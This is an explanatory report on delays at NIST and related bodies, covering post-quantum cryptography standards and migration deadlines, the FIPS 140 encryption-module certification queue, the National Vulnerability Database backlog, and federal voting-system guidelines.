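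FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other two standards are for digital signatures. ML-DSA, in FIPS 204, is based on a kind of mathematics known as lattices, as ML-KEM is. SLH-DSA, in FIPS 205, relies only on hash functions. It is slower than ML-DSA and its signatures are much larger, but it should remain secure if someone finds a way to break the lattice-based schemes.

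This competition was much slower than the one for AES, which took almost five years from announcement to standard. It was also harder, because NIST needed algorithms for two different jobs and several of the candidates came from branches of mathematics that few cryptographers had studied.

The remaining algorithms are moving slowly too. NIST selected FN-DSA, a signature scheme with shorter signatures than ML-DSA, in July 2022 but had not issued a final standard more than four years later. HQC is the backup for ML-KEM and relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. SecurityWeek's *Data Protection* reported that NIST planned to issue a draft HQC standard in early 2026 and a final one in 2027. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) confirms that HQC was still unfinished in December.

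NIST took 18 months to choose the nine additional signature candidates for the third round. Hay (2026), in *NIST Changed the PQC Landscape Again. What Happens When Your Algorithm Changes?*, expects the round to last two years. If NIST then takes as long to write the standards as it did last time, they will appear around 2030.

The NSA's involvement again worried some people. Daniel Bernstein, who had helped design several candidates, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the agency. He later accused NIST of overstating the strength of the smallest version of ML-KEM, though other cryptographers disputed his calculation. ML-KEM does at least prevent the trick behind Dual EC, because each key comes with new random values and there are no fixed points for anyone to choose in advance.

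### Rainbow and SIKE

Two candidates that reached the later rounds turned out to be breakable on ordinary computers.

Rainbow, a signature scheme, was one of the seven finalists in 2020. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, published an attack on the smallest version in Rainbow's second-round submission. The attack recovered a secret key in 53 hours on average, using a laptop. Larger versions would have taken longer to break, but they would also have been slower and bulkier, which removed much of the reason to choose Rainbow.

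SIKE was a key-exchange scheme with unusually short keys. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round as a possible backup. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack that broke the smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core and the largest in less than a day. SIKE's users had to publish extra information about points on their curves, and the attack combined this with a theorem from 1997.

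These attacks are the best evidence that NIST did not waste time. If it had stopped in July 2020 and standardised all its finalists, Rainbow would have been one of three signature standards. Companies would have spent 19 months building it into products before Beullens broke it, and some would have kept using it long afterwards, as banks did with DES.

SIKE is weaker evidence for patience. It was never a favourite, so a shorter competition would probably not have standardised it. Researchers had known the idea behind it since 2011, and it survived more than four and a half years of the competition. NIST then advanced it 25 days before the attack. More time gives attackers more chances to find a flaw, but no fixed period guarantees that they will find it. Basing standards on different mathematics also helps, so that one discovery can't break all of them.

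The attacks are a weaker excuse for the delay after July 2022. NIST had already chosen the algorithms but took another 25 months to publish the standards. It spent some of that time on public comments and on corrections that changed how the algorithms worked. In April 2024, before the standards were final, Google turned on a version of ML-KEM by default in Chrome. The final version was incompatible, so Google had to switch again, which was little trouble because it can update Chrome in weeks. Companies such as bank card manufacturers could not have taken the same risk, so the 25-month wait harmed them.

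Five of the nine signature schemes now in NIST's third round rely on the same kinds of mathematics as the broken candidates. MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV use the same kind of equations as Rainbow, and SQIsign uses the same kind of maps between curves as SIKE. None of the five has the features that the 2022 attacks exploited, but they still deserve a long evaluation.

### The 2022 Act and the migration deadlines

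The *Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act* became law in December 2022, six years after NIST's call. It left the choice of algorithms to NIST and dealt with getting agencies to use them. The text in the Congressional Record (2022) gave agencies a year to submit an inventory of their vulnerable systems. It also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) a year from the publication of NIST's standards to require agencies to set priorities and plan their migration, but set no date for finishing it.

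NIST published the standards on 13 August 2024, so OMB's guidance was due in August 2025. OMB issued it ten months late, on 24 June 2026, as *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). OMB must also report to Congress on agencies' progress, but this duty ends in August 2029, five years after the standards were published (U.S. Code, 2023) and before the first major deadline.

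Presidents set the dates that Congress had left out. A 2022 memorandum set a goal of completing the federal migration by 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). President Trump's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), brought the deadline for the most important systems forward by four or five years. It also directed regulators to propose a rule requiring many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Coker gives the targets of other governments and of large technology companies.

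| Deadline | Who must or plans to migrate |
|---|---|
| 2028 to 2030 | Critical government systems in Australia, Canada, Japan and the UK, at various milestones |
| 2029 | Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, in full |
| End of 2030 | The most important US federal systems, for key exchange, and contractors under the planned rule |
| End of 2031 | The same federal systems, for digital signatures |
| 2035 | Remaining US federal systems |

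These US dates exclude national security systems, such as classified networks, which follow a separate timetable under the NSA.

NIST published its schedule for retiring the old public-key algorithms in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It will deprecate them after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Until then, agencies may still use the deprecated algorithms at their own risk. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes in 2030, but Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the final version covers all key sizes.

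NIST took almost two years to finalize that draft. OMB had told agencies to align their migration plans with the document and submit them within 120 days, by 22 October 2026. NIST published the final version on 27 October, so any agency that met the deadline had to work from the draft.

Adoption has been fastest where a few companies control the software. By late October 2025, a little over a year after NIST published ML-KEM, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries data for millions of websites, used post-quantum key exchange. Most people got it through an automatic browser update. The figure covers only key exchange between visitors and Cloudflare. Signatures are harder to replace because many more organisations must change at once and the new signatures are bigger. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a P-256 signature.

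Federal agencies are much further behind. GAO checked whether 24 of them had listed their vulnerable encryption, worked out what funding they needed and planned tests. None had fully done all three. GAO partly blamed a shortage of cryptographers and made 89 recommendations. Its findings come from a restricted report of September 2025, and agreeing on a public version took another year, so some agencies may have improved since. NIST estimates that replacing the old algorithms everywhere could take 10 to 20 years, which would end between 2034 and 2044 if counted from August 2024.

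NIST also has fewer people to help. CyberScoop (2026) reported that by early 2026 NIST had lost more than 700 jobs in a year, including 89 at the laboratory that oversees testing of encryption products. The June executive order directed NIST to speed up that testing, which already had long queues, but provided no new money.

### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM hides a secret in a set of linear equations, with a small random error added to each answer. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but nobody knows a practical method that works with them once there are hundreds of unknowns.

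The coefficients of the equations form a large grid of numbers. In an unstructured lattice system, every number in the grid is chosen separately at random. ML-KEM builds the grid from 256-by-256 blocks and calculates all 65,536 numbers in each block from 256 numbers. This makes ML-KEM fast and keeps its keys small, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. NIST considered an unstructured candidate, FrodoKEM, and dropped it in 2022, largely because it was less efficient.

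Anthropic used unreleased versions of its Claude models to find a quantum attack that exploits this pattern, and published the attack on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported the company's view that the attack posed no real-world risk. Several outside cryptographers had received the results on 16 November, and their panel published its verdict in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as Anthropic's papers.

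The panel found that the attack changes how security grows with block size. If the number of blocks stays fixed and each has n rows, the attack takes roughly n^(c log n) steps, where c is a constant. Doubling n from 256 to 512 increases the number of digits in that total by only about a quarter, whereas it would roughly double the number of digits for the best earlier attacks. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

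The stronger versions of NIST's standards, however, keep the block size n at 256 and use more blocks, which increases the computation the new attack needs. The constant is also enormous. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, whereas trying every possible 128-bit key takes only 2^128. For now, the older attacks still need far less computation than the new one, and they are impractical too.

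The panel expected others to improve the attack soon. It advised users to keep migrating, since a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old algorithms. It also advised them to choose the strongest version of the new standards that their systems could handle, and urged NIST to prioritise standards based on more varied mathematics, even if they were less efficient. Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them.

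### The response in December

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It responded in three days, much faster than the roughly ten years it took to remove Dual EC after the first warning. This was largely because Anthropic published the attack in full and independent experts had already spent two weeks checking it. NIST's statement contained no technical analysis of its own.

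A second set of discoveries was harder to judge because it was secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their migration at once. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

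None of them named the algorithms. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work, which leaves the public to guess about the rest. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If so, data protected by those curves would be in danger whether or not anyone builds a quantum computer. Officials would have good reasons to keep such an attack secret while people replace the curves, just as the NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret in the 1970s. But outsiders then have to trust officials about how urgent the problem is, including officials at the NSA, which supplied Dual EC.

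NIST also told organisations to migrate faster and, according to Soghoian, promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms. It had published the existing timetable 37 days before. A standards body can change a date or withdraw its approval that quickly because either step takes only a decision and a new document.

Replacing an algorithm is much slower. If someone made the lattice attack practical in 2027, agencies could sign documents with SLH-DSA, which NIST has already standardised. They would have no standardised alternative for key exchange until NIST finished HQC, and products would then need testing and installation. Some systems use a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker must break both. This protects against a flaw in ML-KEM unless a quantum computer or a new attack on elliptic curves breaks the old algorithm. The panel recommended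 hybrids built on different mathematical foundations, but systems can't yet pair ML-KEM with a standardised HQC.

The speed of migration also depends on who owns the equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, after originally allowing several years. Federal agencies would struggle to match that, since many don't yet have a full list of what they need to replace.

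## Testing encryption products and cataloguing software flaws

A federal agency can use a new encryption algorithm only after NIST has approved it and someone has tested it in a product. The agency also needs a warning if that product later turns out to have a flaw. To meet these needs, NIST runs a certification programme for encryption products and a public database of software flaws. Many other rules depend on these two services, and both fell far behind in the 2020s.

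### How an encryption product gets its certificate

FIPS 140 sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. A module can be a chip, a whole device or a library of code. Federal agencies and many federal contractors must use certified modules when they encrypt sensitive data.

NIST runs the certification programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), they have certified more than 5,000 modules since the programme began. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk from a testing company, put its staff at about 15 people. A module goes through these steps:

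1. The vendor hires one of 23 accredited private laboratories. NIST also assesses the laboratories that test voting machines.
2. The laboratory checks that the module's algorithms give the right answers and that its source of random numbers is unpredictable enough.
3. The laboratory tests the module as a whole, reviews the source code and sends NIST a report. The testing takes two to four months.
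4. The report waits until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee and a reviewer is free.
5. The reviewer sends questions, the laboratory and vendor answer them, and NIST issues a certificate, which usually lasts five years.

NIST reads the laboratory's report but doesn't repeat the tests. Private laboratories can hire more people when demand rises because vendors pay them. The small government team can't expand as easily, so the queue forms at the fourth step. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the total cost of certification at $200,000 or more, which is a much bigger burden for a small vendor than for Microsoft.

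### Three editions and a long queue

NIST published FIPS 140-1 in January 1994, FIPS 140-2 in May 2001 and FIPS 140-3 in March 2019. During the almost 18 years between the second and third editions, NIST issued two drafts of its own, in 2007 and 2009, then abandoned them and adopted an international standard whose text dated from 2012.

The changeover went badly. NIST opened certification under the new edition, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020 and stopped taking new modules under the old one a year later, with some exceptions until April 2022. But Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* found that only 19 modules had completed certification under the new edition by February 2024, nearly two years after the exceptions ended.

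No single series of waiting times covers the whole period, so the table combines figures from Corsec and Lawlor, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), and the records of individual modules in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, part of a project that tracks security certificates.

| Date | State of the queue |
|---|---|
| June to December 2021 | One module waits at least 181 days for a reviewer |
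| February 2024 | Only 19 modules have completed FIPS 140-3 certification |
| September 2025 | 236 modules are with NIST, and the usual wait is 13 to 15 months |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | An Intel module waits 250 days for a reviewer and 341 days in all |
| May 2025 to June 2026 | An Amazon module waits 329 days for a reviewer and 377 days in all |
| November 2026 | 182 modules are with NIST, but few are still waiting for a reviewer |

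ABI Research estimated a longer wait of nearly two years before a review could begin. These waits are in addition to the time the laboratory needs for its own work.

On 21 September 2026 the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a "Historical" list. Under NIST's rules, agencies can keep using the old modules in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones. Allison warns in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that defence contractors relying on Historical certificates will have weaker evidence in an audit, though Allison's employer sells an alternative.

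By December, buyers had a reasonable choice of ordinary encryption modules but far fewer that could resist a quantum computer. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3, of which 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main post-quantum algorithms. OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries, added both algorithms in April 2025 and got its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products must then test and release their own updates, so their customers wait longer.

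A module for the programming language Go was certified more quickly. Geomys, which maintains it, had finished the main tests by February 2026 but could not submit the report until it had a separate certificate for the module's source of randomness. The module received its own certificate in November, nine months after its release.

### Certified or patched

A certificate covers a particular version of a module in a particular configuration, which causes problems when certification is slow and the software changes often.

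Suppose a vendor submits version 1.0 of a module in January 2024 and releases a patch every month. If certification takes two years, the certificate arrives in January 2026 and covers version 1.0, which is 24 patches out of date. An agency can run the certified version without any of those fixes, or the current version without a certificate. If the vendor then submits its newest version, the next certificate arrives in January 2028. By then version 1.0 is 48 patches behind, and the newly certified version is 24 behind.

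The vendor could keep the gap at 24 patches by submitting every patch, but it would then have 24 versions of one product in the queue at once, which would make everyone else wait longer. Cutting the wait to three months would help much more. With the same pattern of submissions, the certified copy would never be more than six patches behind.

In practice, vendors can often fix flaws without giving up certification. Only the cryptographic module needs a certificate, so vendors keep it small and can patch the rest of the product freely. NIST also has procedures for updating a certificate after a security fix, and OpenSSL's certificate covers version 3.5.9, not the original 3.5.0. These measures don't help when the flaw is in the certified code and the certificate update has to wait.

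Certification can even introduce a flaw. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) describes a certified YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, that was weaker than the ordinary model because of self-tests FIPS 140 required. The article also repeats a sales engineer's claim that over 90% of customers who buy one company's certified hardware turn off its certified mode. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that some buyers want the certificate for their paperwork without using the certified configuration. The article still defends certification as a minimum requirement for purchasing because it drove many worthless encryption products off the market.

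### How NIST shortened the queue

NIST first tried to shorten the wait in 2024, when it began issuing interim certificates to waiting modules after a less rigorous review. These certificates lasted two years instead of five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), by atsec, another testing laboratory, described the queue as much improved by the end of that year. Lawlor said in October 2025 that the interim certificates had not significantly shortened the wait. Both could be right, because new modules may have replaced the ones that NIST cleared. The interim certificates also postponed some of the work, since the first ones were due to expire in mid-2026.

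The second attempt worked better. In October 2025 NIST told laboratories that it would do narrower reviews of some simpler modules, such as software at the lowest security level. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026. By 24 November 2026 it had nearly eliminated the queue. Only 12 of the 174 modules on its public list were waiting for a review, and eight of those had waited less than a month. The other four were SK hynix storage drives that had waited 11 to 16 months, possibly because of unpaid fees.

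The narrower reviews are the most likely cause of the improvement, which a fall in demand doesn't explain. Laboratories were testing 243 modules in September 2025 and 233 the following June, according to Lawlor and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026). The narrower reviews may also miss more flaws, which would take much longer to notice than a shorter queue.

In the longer term, NIST plans to have laboratories submit their evidence in a standard format that software could check, leaving people to review the difficult parts. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), from NIST, testing laboratories and companies including Amazon and Cisco, have been developing the system. It was still a pilot in October 2025, and NIST (2026) was asking for comments on a guide to it in April 2026, so automation probably had little to do with the shorter queue.

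### What the flaw database adds

The National Vulnerability Database dates from 2005. When someone reports a software flaw publicly, a separate programme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives it an identifier and a basic description. NIST's database copies the record within about an hour. Contractors working for NIST then "enrich" it with four kinds of information:

- a score for how severe the flaw is
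- the type of programming mistake behind it
- the products and versions it affects, in a format that software can read
- links to other public sources

The product list is the most useful part for an organisation with thousands of computers, because scanning software can compare it with the organisation's installed software and find the machines that need a patch. Without the list, a person has to read the description and work out which machines are affected. The list is also the slowest part to produce, because many vendors struggle with NIST's format and analysts often have to redo their entries.

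### Why the work stalled

NIST mostly kept up until 2024. That February, its contract for the analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the problem to January 2021, when a larger company bought the contractor. The contract was reserved for small businesses, so the contractor could not compete for its renewal. NIST managers knew this by July 2022 but did not have a replacement contract until May 2024. The new analysts were not fully trained until November.

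NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 flaws were unprocessed at the start of June, so it had to process roughly 3,250 of them a month, plus some 3,000 new ones. The auditors put the total at 6,200 a month. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the auditors estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed only 5,300. NIST could have made this calculation before announcing its target. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

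Another agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, was already doing much of the same work. CISA started its own enrichment service in May 2024, but NIST did not use the results until March 2025 because NIST's system could not show where the information had come from. The two agencies used the same contractor, and the auditors found at least 21,000 cases of duplicated work. The duplication wasted only about $200,000, but it also took up analysts' time while the backlog was growing.

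The delays also affected the most dangerous flaws. CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to be using, and civilian agencies must fix those within two weeks. Of the 226 listed flaws that the auditors checked, 34% each took NIST more than one working day to enrich. NIST says it always gave these flaws priority, but it had set no deadline for its analysts to enrich them.

### The audit and the narrower scope

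The audit began in May 2025 and the report came out a year later. It found that NIST had no strategic plan for the database and recommended, among other things, that the agency stop scoring flaws others had already scored. Nearly 80% of the organisations that submit flaws now include a score. The auditors also questioned the scores' reliability. Their own specialists independently scored 69 flaws twice and gave identical answers for only eight. This was a strict test, because a disagreement on any one component counted as a failure. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and check each other's work.

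NIST enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. At a conference in April 2026, Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

That day, NIST (2026) stopped trying to add details to every flaw it lists. It now gives priority to flaws that meet certain criteria, such as those in critical software, and adds details to the rest only if someone asks and it has time. It also moved every unprocessed flaw published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", which took the backlog out of the queue but left it unprocessed. The new policy was still better than the earlier promises, because users now know which flaws they will have to analyse themselves.

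The number of reports has kept growing. The auditors expected just over 60,000 in 2026, but Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 in the first eight months. The total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Part of the increase comes from a rule change that lets more organisations issue identifiers, and part comes from AI tools that find flaws. In August, NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to redesign the database around AI and automation, with answers due in October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

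### Money, staff and management

NIST's defenders blame its budget, as CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026) notes. Congress gave the agency about $1.46 billion for the 2024 financial year, roughly a tenth less than the year before. Funding for its laboratory programmes, which also pays for its AI centre, fell by about $20 million. The database itself lost its funding from CISA, which had contributed nearly $3.8 million in 2023, about half of the database's funding, and gave nothing in 2024. NIST replaced part of this with $2.3 million that year and $2 million the next.

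The auditors say the manager responsible was unwilling to ask for more money, and NIST's leaders transferred funds only after enrichment had been stopped for more than a month. NIST says the division did ask but received only part of what it needed. The missing $3.8 million was about a quarter of one per cent of NIST's budget. Congress reserves much of that budget for particular purposes, but NIST could probably have found the money if it had treated the database as the critical infrastructure NIST said it was.

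NIST's lawyers argued that several laws together make its database of software flaws necessary, but they conceded that no single law explicitly requires it. One law does require NIST to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software. But no law sets a deadline for adding details to a flaw's entry or provides a fixed sum for doing so, and an agency with too little money will usually cut work that no law protects.

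The job losses since 2025 affected the laboratory that runs both services, but they came too late to have caused either backlog. The database had stalled in 2024, and the certification queue was already long by then. The queue shrank after the cuts because NIST changed how it reviewed modules. The cuts still leave fewer people to handle the next problem, and even a small staffing gap can delay certification. During the government shutdown in October 2025, reviewers kept working but the staff who handled fees did not, and a module can't go to a reviewer until its testing laboratory has paid.

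Certification has one lasting advantage over the database. Vendors pay NIST a fee for each module, so its income grows with its workload, but nobody pays NIST when they report a flaw. If AI tools double the number of reports again, the database will have twice as much work and no extra money unless Congress or another agency provides it.

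## Federal guidelines for voting machines

Voting machines go through much the same certification process as encryption products, but the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) runs it and NIST has only a supporting role. The EAC adopted its current guidelines in February 2021 but did not certify a system to them until July 2025.

### What Congress delegated

Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in 2002, after Florida officials had argued over half-punched ballot cards in the 2000 presidential election. The Act set some requirements directly, including access for people with disabilities. It created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to handle most of the technical detail in the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines.

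Congress meant the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to help states, not regulate them. Representative Robert Ney, one of the Act's main drafters, said the commission's name was "not an accident", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). The President appoints the four commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Congress apparently intended the two parties to hold two seats each. Any action needs three votes, so neither party can act alone.

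A new edition of the guidelines involves several other bodies, which Shanton describes:

1. The Technical Guidelines Development Committee, chaired by NIST's director, helps the EAC's executive director write a draft. NIST provides technical support.
2. Two advisory boards review the draft for at least 90 days, and the public can comment.
3. The commissioners vote on whether to adopt it.
4. The EAC, again with NIST's help, accredits private laboratories to test systems against the new edition.

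The EAC has complained to Congress about part of this arrangement. It argued that the guidelines are a core responsibility for the EAC but a secondary one for NIST, whose director chairs the drafting committee. A resolution by the EAC Standards Board (2026), one of the two advisory boards, quotes this argument.

### Twenty years on one edition

Most of the dates below come from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems*, a study of why the newest guidelines have taken so long to reach voters.

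| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | The Help America Vote Act becomes law | |
| December 2005 | The EAC adopts version 1.0 | About 3 years |
| Early 2009 | The EAC certifies the first system to version 1.0 | Just over 3 years |
| March 2015 | The EAC adopts version 1.1 | About 6 years |
| February 2021 | The EAC adopts version 2.0 | Almost 6 years |
| December 2022 | The EAC accredits the first laboratory for version 2.0 | 22 months |
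| February 2023 | A manufacturer submits the first application | 2 months |
| July 2025 | The EAC certifies Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 | 29 months |
| November 2025 | The EAC certifies Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | The EAC certifies VotingWorks' system | 10 months |

No manufacturer ever submitted a system for version 1.1, the EAC's first revision, so it had no effect on the machines people voted on. Manufacturers could still get new products certified to version 1.0 and probably saw no reason to pay for a redesign. Version 2.0 was a much bigger change, with stricter rules on security, accessibility and ballot secrecy. It was the first revision that any product met, almost 23 years after the Act.

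The EAC took four years and five months after adopting version 2.0 to certify a system to it, more than a year longer than it took for version 1.0. The EAC defends the two waits as "on par", but the earlier one was also easier to justify because the EAC was still building its certification programme, which did not fully open until January 2007.

No laboratory was accredited to test against version 2.0 until 22 months after the EAC adopted it. The first application from a manufacturer arrived only two months later, which suggests that at least one manufacturer could have started sooner.

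Certification has sped up slightly. By October 2026, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's public register, *Certified Voting Systems*, listed four systems from three manufacturers certified to version 2.0. Two of them are Hart's first system and an updated version of it.

### The empty commission

From December 2010 to January 2015, and again from March 2018 to February 2019, the EAC lacked the three commissioners it needs to act. All four seats were empty for most of the first period, when Senate Republicans were trying to abolish the agency, according to *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026).

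The EAC's periods without a quorum add up to about five years, a third of the time between versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the guidelines. The Congressional Research Service blames them for notable delays in updating the guidelines and accrediting laboratories. The EAC adopted version 1.1 within three months of regaining its quorum in 2015, so the draft had probably needed only a vote.

The EAC had a quorum from 2019 until July 2026, when President Trump removed the remaining members. Vacancies on the commission therefore don't explain why laboratory accreditation and testing were slow after February 2021.

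### Thousands of tests and few manufacturers

A laboratory may have to check a voting system against about 1,200 requirements. Many apply to several components, such as a scanner and the device that marks ballots, so fully testing a system can involve 6,000 to 8,000 tests. Manufacturers typically pay about $1 million for this testing, according to people the U.S. Election Assistance Commission interviewed. That is several times the usual cost of certifying an encryption module.

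Testing Hart's system reportedly took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory staff time. That is about six months of work for a team of six, so the tests alone don't explain a wait of more than two years. Manufacturers also have to fix any problems the laboratory finds. When a requirement is ambiguous, they or the laboratory can ask the EAC for an official interpretation, which takes more time.

The first applicants bear most of this burden, because later ones can rely on the interpretations. The EAC expects future certifications to be faster. VotingWorks, a non-profit whose system is the first with open-source software to gain federal certification, still needed nearly two years.

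Few companies make voting systems, which limits how quickly a new edition of the guidelines can spread. When the EAC published its study, five manufacturers had systems in testing or had applied. They included two of the largest, Election Systems & Software and Liberty Vote (formerly Dominion). Larger companies have to maintain the machines they have sold while designing new ones. Their customers often wait for them, because switching manufacturers means retraining staff and losing the trade-in value of old machines.

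Manufacturers' clearest influence is over timing. A company that doesn't like a new edition can decline to build for it, and when all of them did so with version 1.1, the edition failed. They also influence the text, because the interpretations they request inform the next draft. This is reasonable, since manufacturers find the ambiguities first, but it gives them a way to shape the guidelines that voters don't have.

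### State approval and irregular money

Almost every state has its own approval process, which a federally certified machine must also pass before it can be used in a polling place. One manufacturer told the EAC that "no state does it the same way". In Texas, a panel of examiners inspects each system and questions its maker, and the state then holds a public hearing. Maryland chooses one system for the whole state. Some officials said their process could add up to a year.

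Some state laws cite an old edition of the federal guidelines, such as version 1.0 or even the federal standards of 2002. Because parts of version 2.0 conflict with those editions, such a law could prohibit the newer, more secure machines. This is the main danger of incorporating a fixed edition by reference, and only the state's legislature can reliably fix it. A few states instead approve new systems only if they meet the latest edition.

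Counties then have to find the money for new machines, and buying them can take years even when everyone agrees that the old ones must be replaced. Louisiana chose a supplier in 2018, but the governor cancelled the contract after the state's procurement chief found that officials had mishandled the bidding. A 2021 law added another round of checks. In 2025, the state was still testing possible replacements, and its secretary of state said it was "impossible to find parts" for the machines in use.

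Federal money has come in rounds that were badly timed for the guidelines. After the 2002 Act, Congress provided $3.65 billion for elections, and states spent much of it on machines. But the EAC certified no system to version 1.0 until 2009, so many counties must have bought theirs before any product met it. Congress authorised another $1.2 billion between 2018 and 2020, and counties bought heavily again, but version 2.0 did not appear until February 2021. Each round committed counties to the older technology for about ten years, which is how long they keep their machines.

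### When the new machines will arrive

The EAC forecast when counties will replace their machines by looking at how long they kept earlier ones. But 45% of the equipment in its data will still be in use in 2026, so nobody knows how long it will last. Leaving those machines out would make equipment look shorter-lived than it is, so the EAC used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients in a study are still alive.

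The method calculates the risk of retirement at each age. If 100 scanners reach their ninth year and counties retire 10 of them that year, the risk at that age is 10%. If counties retire 18 of the remaining 90 the following year, the risk rises to 20%. The EAC calculated these risks from the historical data and applied them to the machines expected to be in use in 2026, in a simulation that advanced one federal election at a time.

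| By the federal election of | Share of 2026 equipment replaced |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 16% |
| 2030 | 37% |
| 2032 | 54% |

The replacements won't all meet version 2.0, since manufacturers still sell systems certified to version 1.0. Half of the country's equipment is therefore unlikely to conform before 2032, 11 years after the EAC adopted the guidelines, and will probably take longer. The manufacturers' trade association, the American Council for Election Technology, is more optimistic and expects nationwide deployment to begin around 2029. Some counties have postponed purchases until they can buy version 2.0 machines, which could speed up deployment, but judging by the EAC's interviews, few seem to have done so.

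The EAC estimated that replacing all voting equipment in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion. It took average prices from a 2021 study of hundreds of contracts and added the midpoint of each range of price increases that manufacturers expect for version 2.0. It then adjusted for inflation and multiplied by the number of devices needed.

| Device | 2021 price | Expected increase | 2028 price | National cost |
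|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot-marking device, which prints a voter's choices on paper | $3,665 | 35–50% | $5,598 | $1.53 billion |
| Hand-fed scanner, for polling places | $5,611 | 20–30% | $7,517 | $904 million |
| Batch-fed scanner, for large numbers of ballots | $80,157 | 20–30% | $107,388 | $275 million |

The cost of replacing voting machines depends largely on how people vote. It would be about $20 per registered voter in places where everyone who votes in person uses a machine to mark or record their choices, and about $8 elsewhere, where most people mark a paper ballot by hand.

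The estimate for the machines themselves may be too high. The EAC checked it against Georgia, where it expects new machines to cost $182 million. Georgia's 2019 contract came to $146 million in 2028 dollars, but that appears to have covered training, electronic voter lists and ten years of licence fees as well. Of that, the machines and scanners cost $94 million, about half the new estimate. Expected price increases explain part of the difference, and they come from the trade association's informal survey of its own members, who would benefit if Congress budgeted generously. But the estimate leaves out maintenance and software fees, which can match the purchase price over a machine's life.

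### The White House and the barcodes

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EAC to amend version 2.0. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14248* (2025) explains that the order called for a paper record that voters can check and an end to ballots that store votes in a barcode or QR code, except where people with disabilities need them. Some ballot-marking devices print such a code beside a readable list of the voter's choices, but the scanner counts votes from the code, which voters can't read.

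The order also required the EAC to take "appropriate action" within 180 days to review systems under the new standards and rescind all certificates based on older ones. When Trump signed it, no system had been certified to version 2.0, so rescinding the older certificates immediately would have left the country with no federally certified voting systems.

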